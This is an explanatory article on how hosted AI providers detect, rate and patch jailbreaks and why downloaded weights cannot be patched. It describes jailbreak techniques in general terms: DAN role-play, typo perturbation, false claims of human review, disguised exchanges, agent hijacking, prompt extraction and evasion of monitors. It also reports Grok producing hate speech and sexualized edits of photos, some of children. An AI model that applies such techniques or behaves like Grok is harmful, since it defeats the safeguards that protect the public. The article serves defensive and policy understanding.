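# Patching jailbreaks after release in hosted AI models, and why frozen local weights cannot be patched

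## Jailbreaks and the parts of a hosted model that can be changed

A large language model produces text by repeatedly calculating which word or piece of a word is likely to come next. The calculation uses the model's weights, the billions of numbers that are set during training and determine how the model behaves. Anyone with the weights file and a powerful enough computer can run the model. Most people don't have the file and use a hosted model, which runs on the servers of its developer or a cloud company. They reach it through an app or through an API, which lets other software use the model. Some developers publish their weights, and every downloaded copy is then stored on a machine that the publisher does not control.

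Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with weapons or breaking into computers. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards. Typically the attacker adds text around a question that the model would refuse if it were asked alone. The word comes from mobile phones. In February 2023, Vice compared jailbreaking ChatGPT to jailbreaking an iPhone to run unsanctioned apps.

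CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a paper from a Washington think tank, defines a universal jailbreak as one where the same added text works across many different requests, and a narrow (or non-universal) jailbreak as one that works for only one or a few. The difference is one of degree. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge in which participants tried to get eight questions about chemical weapons past an early version of the company's defences. Of the 339 people who succeeded with the first question, four got answers to all eight, and each of them needed an estimated 33 hours or more. Getting the last answer after the first seven took at least another three hours of active work. Anthropic is most concerned about a jailbreak that is both universal within a dangerous field and "highly effective", meaning that the answers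 stay about as detailed and correct as an unguarded model's. Many jailbreaks are not highly effective, because the changes that get a question past the safeguards also make the answer worse.

Tests of jailbreak defences commonly report an attack success rate and a false positive rate. The attack success rate is the share of jailbreak attempts that obtain the harmful answer sought, and it depends on what the tester counts as an answer. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, counted an attempt as a success only if the response actually answered the question, not if it gave a general description of the topic. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that a safeguard blocks or reroutes. A defence that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero, but it would be useless because it would also refuse every harmless request.

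### The path of one request

When someone uses a jailbreak to ask a hosted chatbot about producing a dangerous chemical, the provider can intervene at several points before and after the reply.

The first part a provider can change is an account's access. Anthropic lets some customers use its models without the usual blocking of outputs, after its staff manually vet the organisation and its security practices. A provider can ban an account, withdraw an exemption or restrict a model to a smaller group. None of these changes requires training, so they can take effect as soon as the provider decides on them. A provider can also cut off all public access, as Anthropic did with its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

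Next, the service places a system prompt before the user's text, with standing instructions from the operator, in ordinary language, about how the model should behave. Once the provider ships an edit to this prompt, it applies to every new conversation. In October 2024, Anthropic wrote on the page of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that if a proper patch for a jailbreak was not ready, it would adjust the model's prompt as a stopgap to reinforce the safety constraints. However, the model may not follow the instructions. In February 2023, a start-up founder, Kevin Liu, got Microsoft's Bing chatbot to disclose all of its instructions, even though they included a rule against disclosing them.

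The user's text also goes to an input classifier. A safety classifier is a separate model, usually smaller than the one it protects, that sorts safe from unsafe content in a particular area of risk. It scores each exchange, and the provider blocks the exchange if the score passes a threshold. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the threshold is 0.8, a new jailbreak that scores 0.7 gets through. The provider can stop the attack with one edit by lowering the threshold to 0.6, but this also blocks every harmless chemistry question that scores between 0.6 and 0.8. Alternatively, the provider can retrain the classifier, hoping to raise the jailbreak's score to, say, 0.95 without changing the scores of the harmless questions.

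Retraining a classifier takes longer than moving its threshold. Anthropic says building a new classifier takes 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it takes one to two hours, after which getting it into production can add days. The company allows one to ten days for classifier adjustments in general. Retraining is practical because of the method described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), in which a language model generates training examples from written rules about which content is harmful and which is permissible. When a new threat appears, Anthropic can revise the rules and generate new examples.

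If the input classifier lets a request through, the remaining safeguard is in the model's weights. Developers put it there by reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, they typically show the system thousands of requests that it should not answer, and it learns to recognise similar ones with only partial success. To change this safeguard, the provider has to train the model further and release a new version. A small correction need not take long. OpenAI told a reporter in December 2022 that it was updating ChatGPT's model weekly. But new weights affect every answer the model gives, including those to ordinary users, so there is far more to test. Anthropic expects to need weeks to months when an attack exposes a fundamental weakness that requires a new kind of defence or a change of architecture.

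An output classifier checks the reply as the model writes it. In Anthropic's design, the classifier updates its score with each new fragment of text, so it can stop an answer partway without making the user wait for a complete check. Because it examines the model's output, it catches many attacks whose prompts look innocent. The input classifier catches attempts to get around the output classifier, such as requests for the answer in disguised form. Developers can add further layers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a September 2026 account of preparations for its GPT-6 Astra model, reports that the company added activation classifiers, which work on the model's internal calculations, for the earlier GPT-5.6 to detect misuse for cyberattacks.

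The last point where the provider can make changes is offline review, which happens after the reply has been sent. It cannot take back an answer, but no user is waiting for it, so the provider can use larger and slower classifiers. Under Anthropic's 2024 plan, a cheap model scanned the traffic and passed anything suspicious to a stronger one. Providers use what they find to ban accounts and to retrain the real-time classifiers, which helps more against the next attack. Changes to offline review don't directly affect what the user sees, but they determine how soon the provider notices that another layer has failed.

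### The same request on a downloaded copy

Now the same person downloads a model and types the same text into it at home. The publisher has no account to ban. The person can write any system prompt or leave it out. Neither classifier runs unless the person installs one, and someone attempting a jailbreak has little reason to do that. No offline review takes place because the conversation never leaves the machine. Only the refusals trained into the weights remain, unchanged since the day of the download.

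OpenAI writes in its *gpt-oss model card* that determined attackers could fine-tune its open-weight models (train them a little further) to bypass refusals, and that OpenAI could then neither add mitigations nor revoke access. OpenAI called the document a "model card" instead of its usual "system card" because the weights are one component that other people will build into many different systems. It says some of those people will need to add their own safeguards to match those in OpenAI's hosted products.

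The protection built into a model's weights depends on how the publisher trained it. Shen and colleagues put their forbidden questions to Dolly, an early open model without this kind of safety training, and it answered 86% of them without a jailbreak. Vicuna, another open model, answered 48% without a jailbreak and 95% with the most effective one.

### "Do Anything Now"

The first cycle of patch and new variant began within weeks of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. A 22-year-old student who gave his name as Walker told Getahun (2023, *Breaking ChatGPT*) that he spent about an hour and a half writing a prompt that asked the chatbot to play DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a character not bound by the usual rules. He posted it on Reddit in December. The prompt worked on nearly any subject, so it was universal in the sense above.

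According to The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023), some users found within days that the DAN prompt was failing. They suspected that OpenAI was closing the loophole, but OpenAI declined to comment on DAN. Redditors reworded the prompt until it worked again and posted new versions such as DAN 2.0 and DAN 3.0. By February, asking the model to pretend was no longer enough, and DAN 5.0 added a game in which the character lost points for stepping out of its role. Sean McGregor, founder of the Responsible AI Collaborative, told Getahun that these efforts were helping OpenAI, since every successful prompt gave it an example to patch against.

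Users' reports are weak evidence about what OpenAI changed, or when, but Shen and colleagues, most of them at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, tested jailbreaks directly. They collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared online between December 2022 and December 2023. From the eleven largest families, including DAN's, they picked 55 prompts and tried each one five times on each of 390 forbidden questions. They then repeated the test on three dated versions of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time.

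| Version of GPT-3.5 (2023) | Success with no jailbreak | Average success of the 55 prompts | Success of the best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 13 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 6 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The jailbreaks' success rates barely changed between March and June, at least in these versions and for these prompts, although people on Reddit believed otherwise. By November the rates had collapsed. The first column of figures shows that the model was no stricter in November about the questions themselves, so OpenAI had apparently found a way to recognise the jailbreak prompts around them. Shen and colleagues checked this by putting harmless questions, such as one plus one, inside the jailbreaks that had stopped working, and the model refused those too. They inferred that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against jailbreak prompts.

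Attackers can evade a defence that recognises the text wrapped around a harmful request by changing that text. When the researchers introduced typing errors into 10% of the words in the prompts, the best success rate rose from 47.7% back to 85.7%, and attackers generally needed fewer than ten rewordings to beat a prompt's earlier score. Three prompts from smaller families still worked more than 80% of the time unaltered. Still, the patch had some lasting effect. The original DAN family stopped spreading after October 2023, which Shen and colleagues tentatively attribute to continued patching. Some attackers also became more discreet. Members of one Discord group asked each other to keep their prompts off public sites, and those prompts took 142 days to reach Reddit.

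David Blunk, one of DAN's later makers, expected the contest over ChatGPT's filters to become less important because he thought open-source imitations would come without restrictions.

### Withstanding attacks and adapting to them

For a long time researchers responded to each successful jailbreak by trying to build a better defence. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) described the aim of this work as a static system that resists all possible jailbreaks. They proposed instead to watch for new jailbreaks and block them quickly after seeing a few examples. They based their argument largely on how poorly earlier defences had performed. Public attacks broke one of the strongest defences of 2024, which alters a model's internal representations of harmful content, within hours of its release. In image recognition, researchers had made little progress on the parallel problem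 despite a decade of work and thousands of papers.

This record is partly explained by how the defences are trained. A classifier or a trained refusal learns the line between harmful and harmless from a finite set of examples. CNAS argues that better data make the learned line more accurate, but that no model generalises perfectly, so some harmful requests will fall on the wrong side. If the defence never changes, attackers can keep searching for those requests, and any that one attacker finds will keep working for all the others.

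Static robustness is still worth pursuing. According to CNAS, Anthropic reported in January 2026 that more than 1,700 hours of attacks on its newest defence had produced no universal jailbreak. The following month the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, published a stronger automated method of attack, and in April it found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. The two figures do not measure a decline, because they come from different companies' systems, but they suggest that a good result against current attacks guarantees little about later ones.

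In practice providers pursue both aims. Anthropic's safety standard requires red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, to show that the system is hard to break, and separately requires "rapid remediation" when someone breaks it anyway. If a serious jailbreak becomes public every 30 days on average, and the provider takes three days to notice and fix each one, the system is open about a tenth of the time. The provider could halve that by making the system twice as hard to break, so that jailbreaks appear every 60 days, or by fixing each one in a day and a half. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available 10 to 20 percent of the time, or less. This was a forecast about its own product, and the company had not yet observed any such rate in service.

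Whether a tenth of the time is tolerable depends on what the attacker needs. Anthropic assumes that someone without expert training who wants to make chemical or biological weapons needs dozens of answers over weeks or months, so an opening of a few days is of limited use to them. It concedes that its protection is weaker where a small amount of help is enough. An attacker who could get everything useful in one afternoon would finish before the patch arrived. A fast patch also doesn't help against a jailbreak that its finder keeps private and that monitoring doesn't detect.

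Adapting to an attack also requires someone who can see it and change the system. The publisher can do neither on a downloaded copy. The three days in the calculation then become indefinite, because the first universal jailbreak for those weights works for as long as anyone has the file.

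## How providers learn of a jailbreak and rate its severity

In the earlier calculation, a provider took three days to notice and fix each public jailbreak. A provider can start working on a fix only after someone at the company has heard of the jailbreak, reproduced it and decided that it matters. Providers learn of jailbreaks from their own logs, from researchers they reward for looking for them, from government testers and from public posts.

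### Reviewing the traffic

The provider's own logs are the only source that doesn't depend on somebody choosing to report a jailbreak. Reviewing them offline can catch a jailbreak while people are using it, and Anthropic also hopes to use this review to measure how often people discover new ones. The company planned to test its monitoring on the systems that its bounty hunters attack. Anthropic knows those people are trying to get past the safeguards, so it can see how many of them the monitors flag.

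Reviewers can look at an account's whole history as well as single exchanges. Anthropic uses an account's activity across its chat app, coding tool and API to calculate a risk score called ARiES. The score combines the user's apparent intent and skill, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential harm. Someone who sends fifty slightly different versions of a refused question can stand out in the account's history even if no single message does.

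However, monitors have weaknesses. When the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested OpenAI's safeguards in 2025, it found universal jailbreaks that worked against the monitoring systems. It also found configuration errors that let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation. Later review is limited for business customers with zero-retention agreements, under which the provider does not store prompts or replies. Classifiers can still check those exchanges as they happen, but a slower model has little or nothing to review afterward.

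### Bounties

Software companies have long paid outsiders who report security flaws, but the practice came late to chatbots. In August 2024, Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* reported that no tech company had a formal process for paying researchers who found safety flaws in a chatbot's outputs. Anthropic was then starting an invitation-only test with HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes. Anthropic's *Model safety bug bounty* offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak in a high-risk field. By May 2025 the rewards ranged from $1,500 to $26,000. Anthropic calculated that the top reward works out at $520 an hour if a skilled attacker needs about 50 hours to find a high-quality universal jailbreak.

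Such finds are rare. In the public chemical weapons challenge, participants held more than 300,000 chats with the system. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, four teams shared $55,000. Only one had a universal jailbreak. Another had a borderline one, and the other two got through with several separate jailbreaks.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) describes the standing programme as of March 2026, which offers rewards of up to $35,000. Anthropic gives accepted applicants free access to a copy of its latest system with the live classifiers, and a set of harmful biological questions to try to make it answer. It pays for universal jailbreaks that produce detailed answers to those questions, so a narrow trick that gets one good answer would probably not earn a reward. Anthropic decides at its sole discretion what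 qualifies.

Participants also sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may not publish any jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after the company has fixed it. This keeps effective techniques away from attackers. But other developers may not hear of a weakness their own models share, and outsiders can't easily check whether the fix worked.

The standing programme covers only biology. Anthropic launched a separate HackerOne programme for cyberattacks around July 1, 2026, when its model Claude Fable 5 returned. Security researchers can use it to submit possible jailbreaks of that model for review. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised a team to monitor its main submission channels around the clock. People outside these programmes can report jailbreaks to an email address given in Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which is separate from the form for ordinary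 security bugs.

### Government testers

Two government bodies, UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), look for flaws under voluntary agreements with developers. The fastest recorded fix from this work was to ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer and visits websites on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two security flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent. They could have let a skilled attacker control the computer the agent was using during a session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

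CAISI first thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker gets an AI agent to follow the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. The combined attack worked about half the time. CAISI reported it immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

That figure is a poor guide to how long patching a jailbreak normally takes, because the attack relied partly on traditional software flaws, which engineers can fix in code without retraining a model. The figure also comes from OpenAI itself. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, confirms that the work led to security improvements but refers readers to the companies' posts for details.

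UK AISI's work with OpenAI was closer to ordinary jailbreak patching. From May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August, UK AISI attacked prototypes of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI strengthened them, and UK AISI attacked again. The teams met about once a week. UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports, which led OpenAI to change the product's engineering, change how it enforced its policies, and train its classifiers further. OpenAI does not say how long each fix took.

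Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) shows why the times would vary. Government testers found that a false claim of human review could get an exchange past an early classifier, and Anthropic patched the weakness. The testers also built a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges so that the usual detection missed them. Anthropic decided that blocking this one technique would leave the underlying weakness in place, so it restructured its safeguards.

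Both companies gave the testers help that a real attacker would not have. Anthropic showed them the classifiers' scores, so they could tell whether a change to an attack brought it closer to success. OpenAI turned off the system that bans accounts. Testers with this access find deep flaws sooner, but some of those flaws would be much harder for a real attacker to reach. By the end of the work with OpenAI, developing a universal attack set off so many moderation flags that a real attacker would probably have lost the account before finishing it.

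Pre-release testing is voluntary, so a developer can decline it. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. UK AISI can still find problems after release, but by then the safeguards are already in use.

### Public posts and private finds

Anthropic pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for universal jailbreaks. The firms also look for leaked API keys, which let software use a customer's account, especially keys from organisations that Anthropic has exempted from its output blocking. Someone with one of those keys could get past the classifiers without a jailbreak.

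Attackers see a publicly posted jailbreak at the same time as the provider, or earlier. Jailbreaks kept private are worse for the provider because they can stay hidden for longer. The Discord group that Shen and colleagues studied kept its prompts off public sites for months. Someone who finds a jailbreak can use it, sell it, publish it or report it, and a bounty makes only reporting more attractive. Even when the finder has good intentions, people other than the developer may get involved. The Amazon researchers' report on Fable 5 reached the US government, which restricted the model within days of its release.

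### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

The provider has to decide which reports to deal with first. In 2025 Anthropic listed four factors that would determine its response, but did not combine them into a score: how widely known the jailbreak was, how good and how universal it was, what the possible fixes would cost to build, and how much those fixes would disturb ordinary users.

At the start of July 2026, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which rates jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It is developing the draft with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Glasswing, its programme for giving trusted organisations access to its most capable cybersecurity model. The scale has five levels, which are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more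 serious than the one below it.

The rater scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of a cybersecurity expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. If many of the answers are wrong and only an expert could pick out the good ones, the score falls.
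- **Breadth** is how many targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little work separates knowing the technique from having a working attack. The expertise that counts here is skill with language models, whereas capability gain concerns expertise in cybersecurity.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public jailbreak gets the full score. One that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter is keeping confidential, gets 0.

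The rater adds the four scores, and the total determines the provisional level. Anthropic can't lower this level but can raise it if the calculation seems to understate the danger, for instance because no fix is possible soon, one particular output is very dangerous in itself, or the jailbreak combines with another open flaw. If the capability gain score is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, whatever the other scores would have been.

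Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives Anthropic's examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4. Getting a model to produce the kind of example found in common tutorials on SQL injection, a standard attack on databases, is rated CJS-0.

Adding the scores has some odd results. Suppose all four axes run from 0 to 4, as capability gain does. One jailbreak gives expert-level help (4) with many kinds of attack (4), but it takes skilled prompting (1) and only a trusted researcher knows it (0), for a total of 9. Another gives modest help (1) with just as many attacks (4), works the first time (4) and is on Reddit (4), for a total of 13. The second is probably more urgent this week, because thousands of people can use it. But if the first leaks as widely,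 its total also rises to 13, with no change in the model. A rating therefore holds only until the technique becomes more widely known, unless the rater uses the discretion to raise it in advance.

### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Anthropic uses the Log4Shell vulnerability to show how the same model behaviour can get different severity ratings at different times. Log4Shell, which became public in December 2021, was a flaw in Log4j, a logging component in a great deal of software. It let attackers run their own code on other people's servers.

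If someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and got it to find Log4Shell, when no other tool or model could, the capability gain would have been large and the rater would have gone on to score the other three axes. Jailbreaking a present-day model to find the same flaw would be rated CJS-0, because every vulnerability scanner already detects it and the capability gain is zero. The other axes would not count, even if the prompt were public and worked on the first attempt.

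This makes sense if the aim is to direct effort to where it prevents harm. Blocking an answer that any scanner gives does little to stop attackers and hinders people trying to fix their software. Anthropic reasoned this way about the Amazon report, pointing out that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities.

This rating has two problems, though. First, it depends on what the finder asked for. A jailbreak tried only on Log4Shell might also work on a flaw that nobody has discovered, so a rater who considers only the submitted example could file a serious bypass as informational. Second, the baseline includes other AI models, including downloadable ones. As those improve, a hosted model's jailbreaks become less severe on this scale even if the provider fixes nothing. If several developers' models all give the same dangerous help, each developer can point to the others and claim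 a low capability gain.

0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, a score for deciding which jailbreaks are eligible for a bounty, treats this situation in nearly the opposite way. It runs from 0 to 10:

score = 10 × (0.25 × share of vendors affected + 0.15 × share of models affected + 0.3 × flexibility across subjects + 0.3 × quality of the harmful output)

A jailbreak with full marks for flexibility and output scores 6.65 from 0DIN if it works on one vendor out of five and one model out of ten, and 10 if it works on all of them. 0DIN's score reflects how much of the industry is affected, while the CJS scale measures how much harm one model adds. A weakness common to every model can therefore get a high score from 0DIN and a low level on the CJS scale.

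### The CNAS proposal

A few days before Anthropic published the details of its scale, CNAS proposed four axes for the US government to use. The axes are not specific to cyberattacks.

| Question for the rater | CJS axis | CNAS axis |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous is what the jailbreak obtains? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many different requests does it work on? | Breadth | Universality |
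| How many people can get or reproduce it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| How much work does it take to use? | Ease of weaponization | (partly diffusion) |
| Does it work in long conversations and agent tasks? | (no separate axis) | Depth |

Depth deserves its own axis because a jailbreak that works for one question and answer may fail when the model has to carry out a long, multi-step task, which is the kind of help a serious attacker would want. According to CNAS, UK AISI developed a jailbreak of Fable 5 for single exchanges within hours, but took days to extend it to longer agent tasks. CNAS gives no scores or thresholds, however, so two officials could agree on every axis and still disagree about what to do.

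CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to run a permanent intake process for newly reported jailbreaks. The agencies would reproduce each jailbreak and its variants, test it on other companies' models, rate its severity, inform the rest of the government and authorise public disclosure. The response would depend on the rating, ranging from a patch to restricting the model to users with verified identities or cutting off public access. The government could also strengthen the systems that the jailbreak puts at risk. The two agencies would meet model providers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders were ahead. CNAS does not propose a duty to report, so the process would still depend on voluntary reports.

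### Who does the scoring

A developer is well placed to rate a jailbreak of its own model because it has the logs and can compare the jailbroken answers with those of an unguarded version. But it also benefits from a low rating, which causes less alarm among customers and officials. The floor rule stops the developer from lowering the rating after the calculation, but the developer's own staff choose the numbers that go into it. The capability gain score matters most, since a zero there determines the whole rating, and outsiders can't check that score without the prompt and the answers.

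Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares AI developers maintaining a jailbreak severity scale to software vendors maintaining the system that scores their own vulnerabilities. It favours moving the scale to an industry body such as OWASP, a non-profit security organisation that is developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project, as are representatives of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, so AI developers would have a say there too.

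Anthropic has taken some steps towards outside judgement. During the Fable 5 dispute it showed the report on the jailbreak to a security expert, Katie Moussouris, who said the company was not paying her, according to an account quoted by Willison (2026). It has since promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and to share the new safeguards for independent testing. Showing a report to an expert helps, but the company still decides whom to ask and when. CNAS's proposal to have CAISI try each jailbreak on other companies' models would be a better check, because it would test the capability gain directly.

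Anthropic still calls its scale for rating jailbreak severity an early draft and is asking for criticism. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping to write it, but that doesn't commit them to using it for jailbreaks of their own models.

### From a rating to a response time

The scale would be most useful if each level had a deadline. When Anthropic announced the proposal, it gave a response time only for the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that someone is using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks. For that class, it promises to begin deploying preliminary mitigations immediately after confirming the severity. For the lower classes, it says only that the rating will help calibrate the response.

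The repair times it published in 2025 depend on how hard the fix is, not on the jailbreak's CJS level. A critical jailbreak might need only a small classifier adjustment, while a medium one might expose a weakness that takes months to remove. If a critical jailbreak needs a new kind of defence, the preliminary mitigations have to keep working for weeks.

Experience with ordinary software gives some reason to be careful about tying deadlines to a severity score alone. Anthropic modelled its proposal on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. US federal agencies long used that system to set their patching deadlines, but the newsletter Resilient Cyber reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA has replaced that approach with one that also considers whether attackers are using a flaw and whether the affected system is exposed. The newsletter similarly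 says that the same jailbreak technique is far more dangerous against a model that can act on a company's live systems than against a customer service chatbot.

Anthropic also promises immediate action only after it has confirmed the severity, and a first assessment can be wrong. CAISI's experts initially judged the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent unexploitable. A triage team that accepted that judgement would have given them low priority, although OpenAI needed only one business day to fix them.

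## Fixes through system prompts, request routing and model versions

Retraining and deploying a classifier can take days, which may be too long for a provider that has just confirmed a serious jailbreak. The provider can edit the system prompt, reroute suspicious requests or switch off a feature almost immediately. Going back to an earlier version of the model takes about a day, and training a new version takes weeks or longer. The quick measures don't change the model's weights, so the underlying weakness remains and can be exploited again if a measure fails.

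### Editing the system prompt

A prompt edit applies to every new conversation, and users don't have to install anything. The best-documented example involves Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", mainly because of xAI's own instructions rather than a jailbreak. The episode still shows how quickly prompt edits take effect and how hard their effects are to predict.

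At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, an xAI code update brought outdated instructions back into Grok's prompt. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI noticed the bad replies the next morning and disabled the bot after the update had been live for 16 hours. Its engineers ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions to see whether the behaviour changed, and traced the problem to three lines. One described Grok as not afraid to offend politically correct people, another instructed it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third instructed it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging.

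None of these lines mentions Hitler or Jews. xAI explained that the lines led Grok to match the earlier posts in a thread, so if a thread already contained hate speech, Grok added to it. PC Gamer reported that Musk blamed a "system prompt regression" that let people manipulate the bot. Deleting three lines takes seconds, but xAI had to run experiments to find them, because it is hard to predict from an instruction's wording how a model will respond. Alex Mahadevan, an AI specialist at the Poynter Institute, told PolitiFact that a single sentence can fundamentally change a chatbot's responses.

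xAI then rewrote the prompt. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that the new text allowed Grok to ignore users who tried to force a partisan answer to a political question. A week after the incident, the newer Grok 4 needed more edits. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web and came across the "MechaHitler" meme, as Willison (2025) recounts. xAI added an instruction not to search the web or X for questions about Grok's identity. It later added the words "even when asked", presumably because people could still get Grok to search by asking it to.

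Each of these edits addressed behaviour that had already caused trouble, and users later found other ways to steer the bot. The Bosnian newspaper Avaz reported that Grok had started telling people that Musk was physically fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. Musk again blamed manipulative prompts.

Prompt edits don't fully control a model even when nobody is attacking it. The New York Times tested Grok's answers to political questions as xAI changed the prompt that July. The Decoder reports that by July 11 the answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions but still leaned left on abortion and discrimination.

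This is because the servers join the system prompt, the conversation so far and the user's latest message into one sequence of text, and the model calculates the next word from all of it. Developers train models to give the system prompt more weight than the user's text, but this is only a tendency, and attackers can look for wording that overcomes it. An attacker may also fool a classifier into giving a low score, but the server will still compare that score with the threshold, whatever the attacker writes. Tufekci (2025), in a New York Times column about the Grok incident, similarly contrasts ordinary code, which gives a computer precise instructions, with system prompts, which can only nudge a model.

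Bad prompt edits reach users as quickly as good ones. Neowin (2025) describes an earlier incident, on May 14, 2025, when someone changed Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. without authorisation, bypassing xAI's review process. Grok began bringing up a non-existent "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI promised stricter review and started publishing its prompts. Publishing them shows attackers the exact wording they have to get around, but it also lets outsiders check for bad instructions, provided the published text is current. Willison found that one of the lines xAI blamed in July did not appear anywhere in its published prompt history, because the company was updating that record by hand.

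Prompt edits are more dependable when users have no reason to defeat them. Willison shows that Anthropic's prompt for Claude Opus 5 includes a notice about the suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026, because the events happened after the model's training data ended. Few users would try to stop the model from using that information. But people will try hundreds of wordings to get around an instruction against helping with a dangerous chemical, so that kind of instruction makes sense as a stopgap while the provider prepares a stronger fix.

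### Sending suspicious requests to a weaker model

A provider can also change which requests reach a model without changing the model. With Claude Fable 5, when a classifier detects a request in a restricted area, the server sends it to a less capable model to answer, and Anthropic tells the user about the switch. At launch in June 2026, the restricted areas were cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers to copy its abilities. The less capable model was then Claude Opus 4.8. By August it was Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

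Once this routing exists, the provider can respond to a new jailbreak by lowering the threshold or adding a subject to the restricted areas. A lower threshold also catches some harmless chemistry questions, but the people asking them get an answer from the fallback model instead of a refusal, and that model is probably good enough for most of them. If a weaker answer inconveniences the average user a fifth as much as a refusal does, the provider can reroute five times as many harmless requests as it could refuse for the same total inconvenience.

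Anthropic relied on this when it released Fable 5 with almost all biology questions going to the weaker model. Anthropic says it would otherwise have had to delay the release by weeks or months while it made the classifier more precise. In its early data, more than 95% of sessions across all subjects had no fallback to the weaker model. In August it retrained the biology classifier, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests.

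Rerouting affects some users much more than the average suggests. Someone asking about a blood test may not notice which model answered, but someone designing a drug may have chosen Fable 5 for the ability they lose when the request is rerouted. Anthropic still reroutes requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and says that Fable 5 is therefore not yet usable for professional biology research. It plans to give those researchers access through a separate programme for approved users.

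Fallback fails completely if the classifier misses the jailbreak, because the request then goes to the strong model as usual. It can also fail when the classifier catches the jailbreak, because the attacker's text still reaches the weaker model, which may be easier to jailbreak. Anthropic argues that a weaker model can't help a malicious user as much, even if it answers. This is convincing for research at the limits of the strong model's ability but much less so for requests that both models can answer well. The weaker model therefore needs its own safeguards, and whenever the provider replaces it with a better one, as Anthropic did with Opus 5, the provider has to check again what the fallback model could give an attacker.

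Telling users about a fallback also helps attackers, because it reveals that their latest wording set off the classifier. This is a cruder version of the classifier scores that Anthropic showed to government testers. But hiding the switch is unfair to other users, who may mistake a weaker answer for the best one available. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it covertly limited how useful the model was for AI research. It reversed the policy by the next day, Goldman (2026) reported.

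An on-screen notice also doesn't help software that calls the model through an API, so the software has to check which model answered, or whether any did. Otherwise a company could test its product with Fable 5 and then unknowingly serve some customers answers from Opus.

### Restricting a feature or an account

The provider can also remove a tool that a jailbreak makes dangerous. If a jailbroken model can control a web browser, the provider can disconnect the browser, and then no prompt can make the model visit a website. This is harder to get around with clever wording than a system prompt is, because ordinary software enforces it. However, every legitimate user also loses the feature, and the model can still write harmful text without any tools.

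Providers often restrict a feature only partly. In late December 2025, people on X were replying to photos of others and asking Grok to edit them into bikinis. Grok complied, including with some photos of children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Elon Musk company bot apologizes for sharing sexualized images of children* (2026). The users needed no jailbreak, although xAI's own rules prohibited the edits. On January 9, twelve days after one of the incidents involving children, xAI limited image generation to paying users. Grok's account had posted an apology for that incident.

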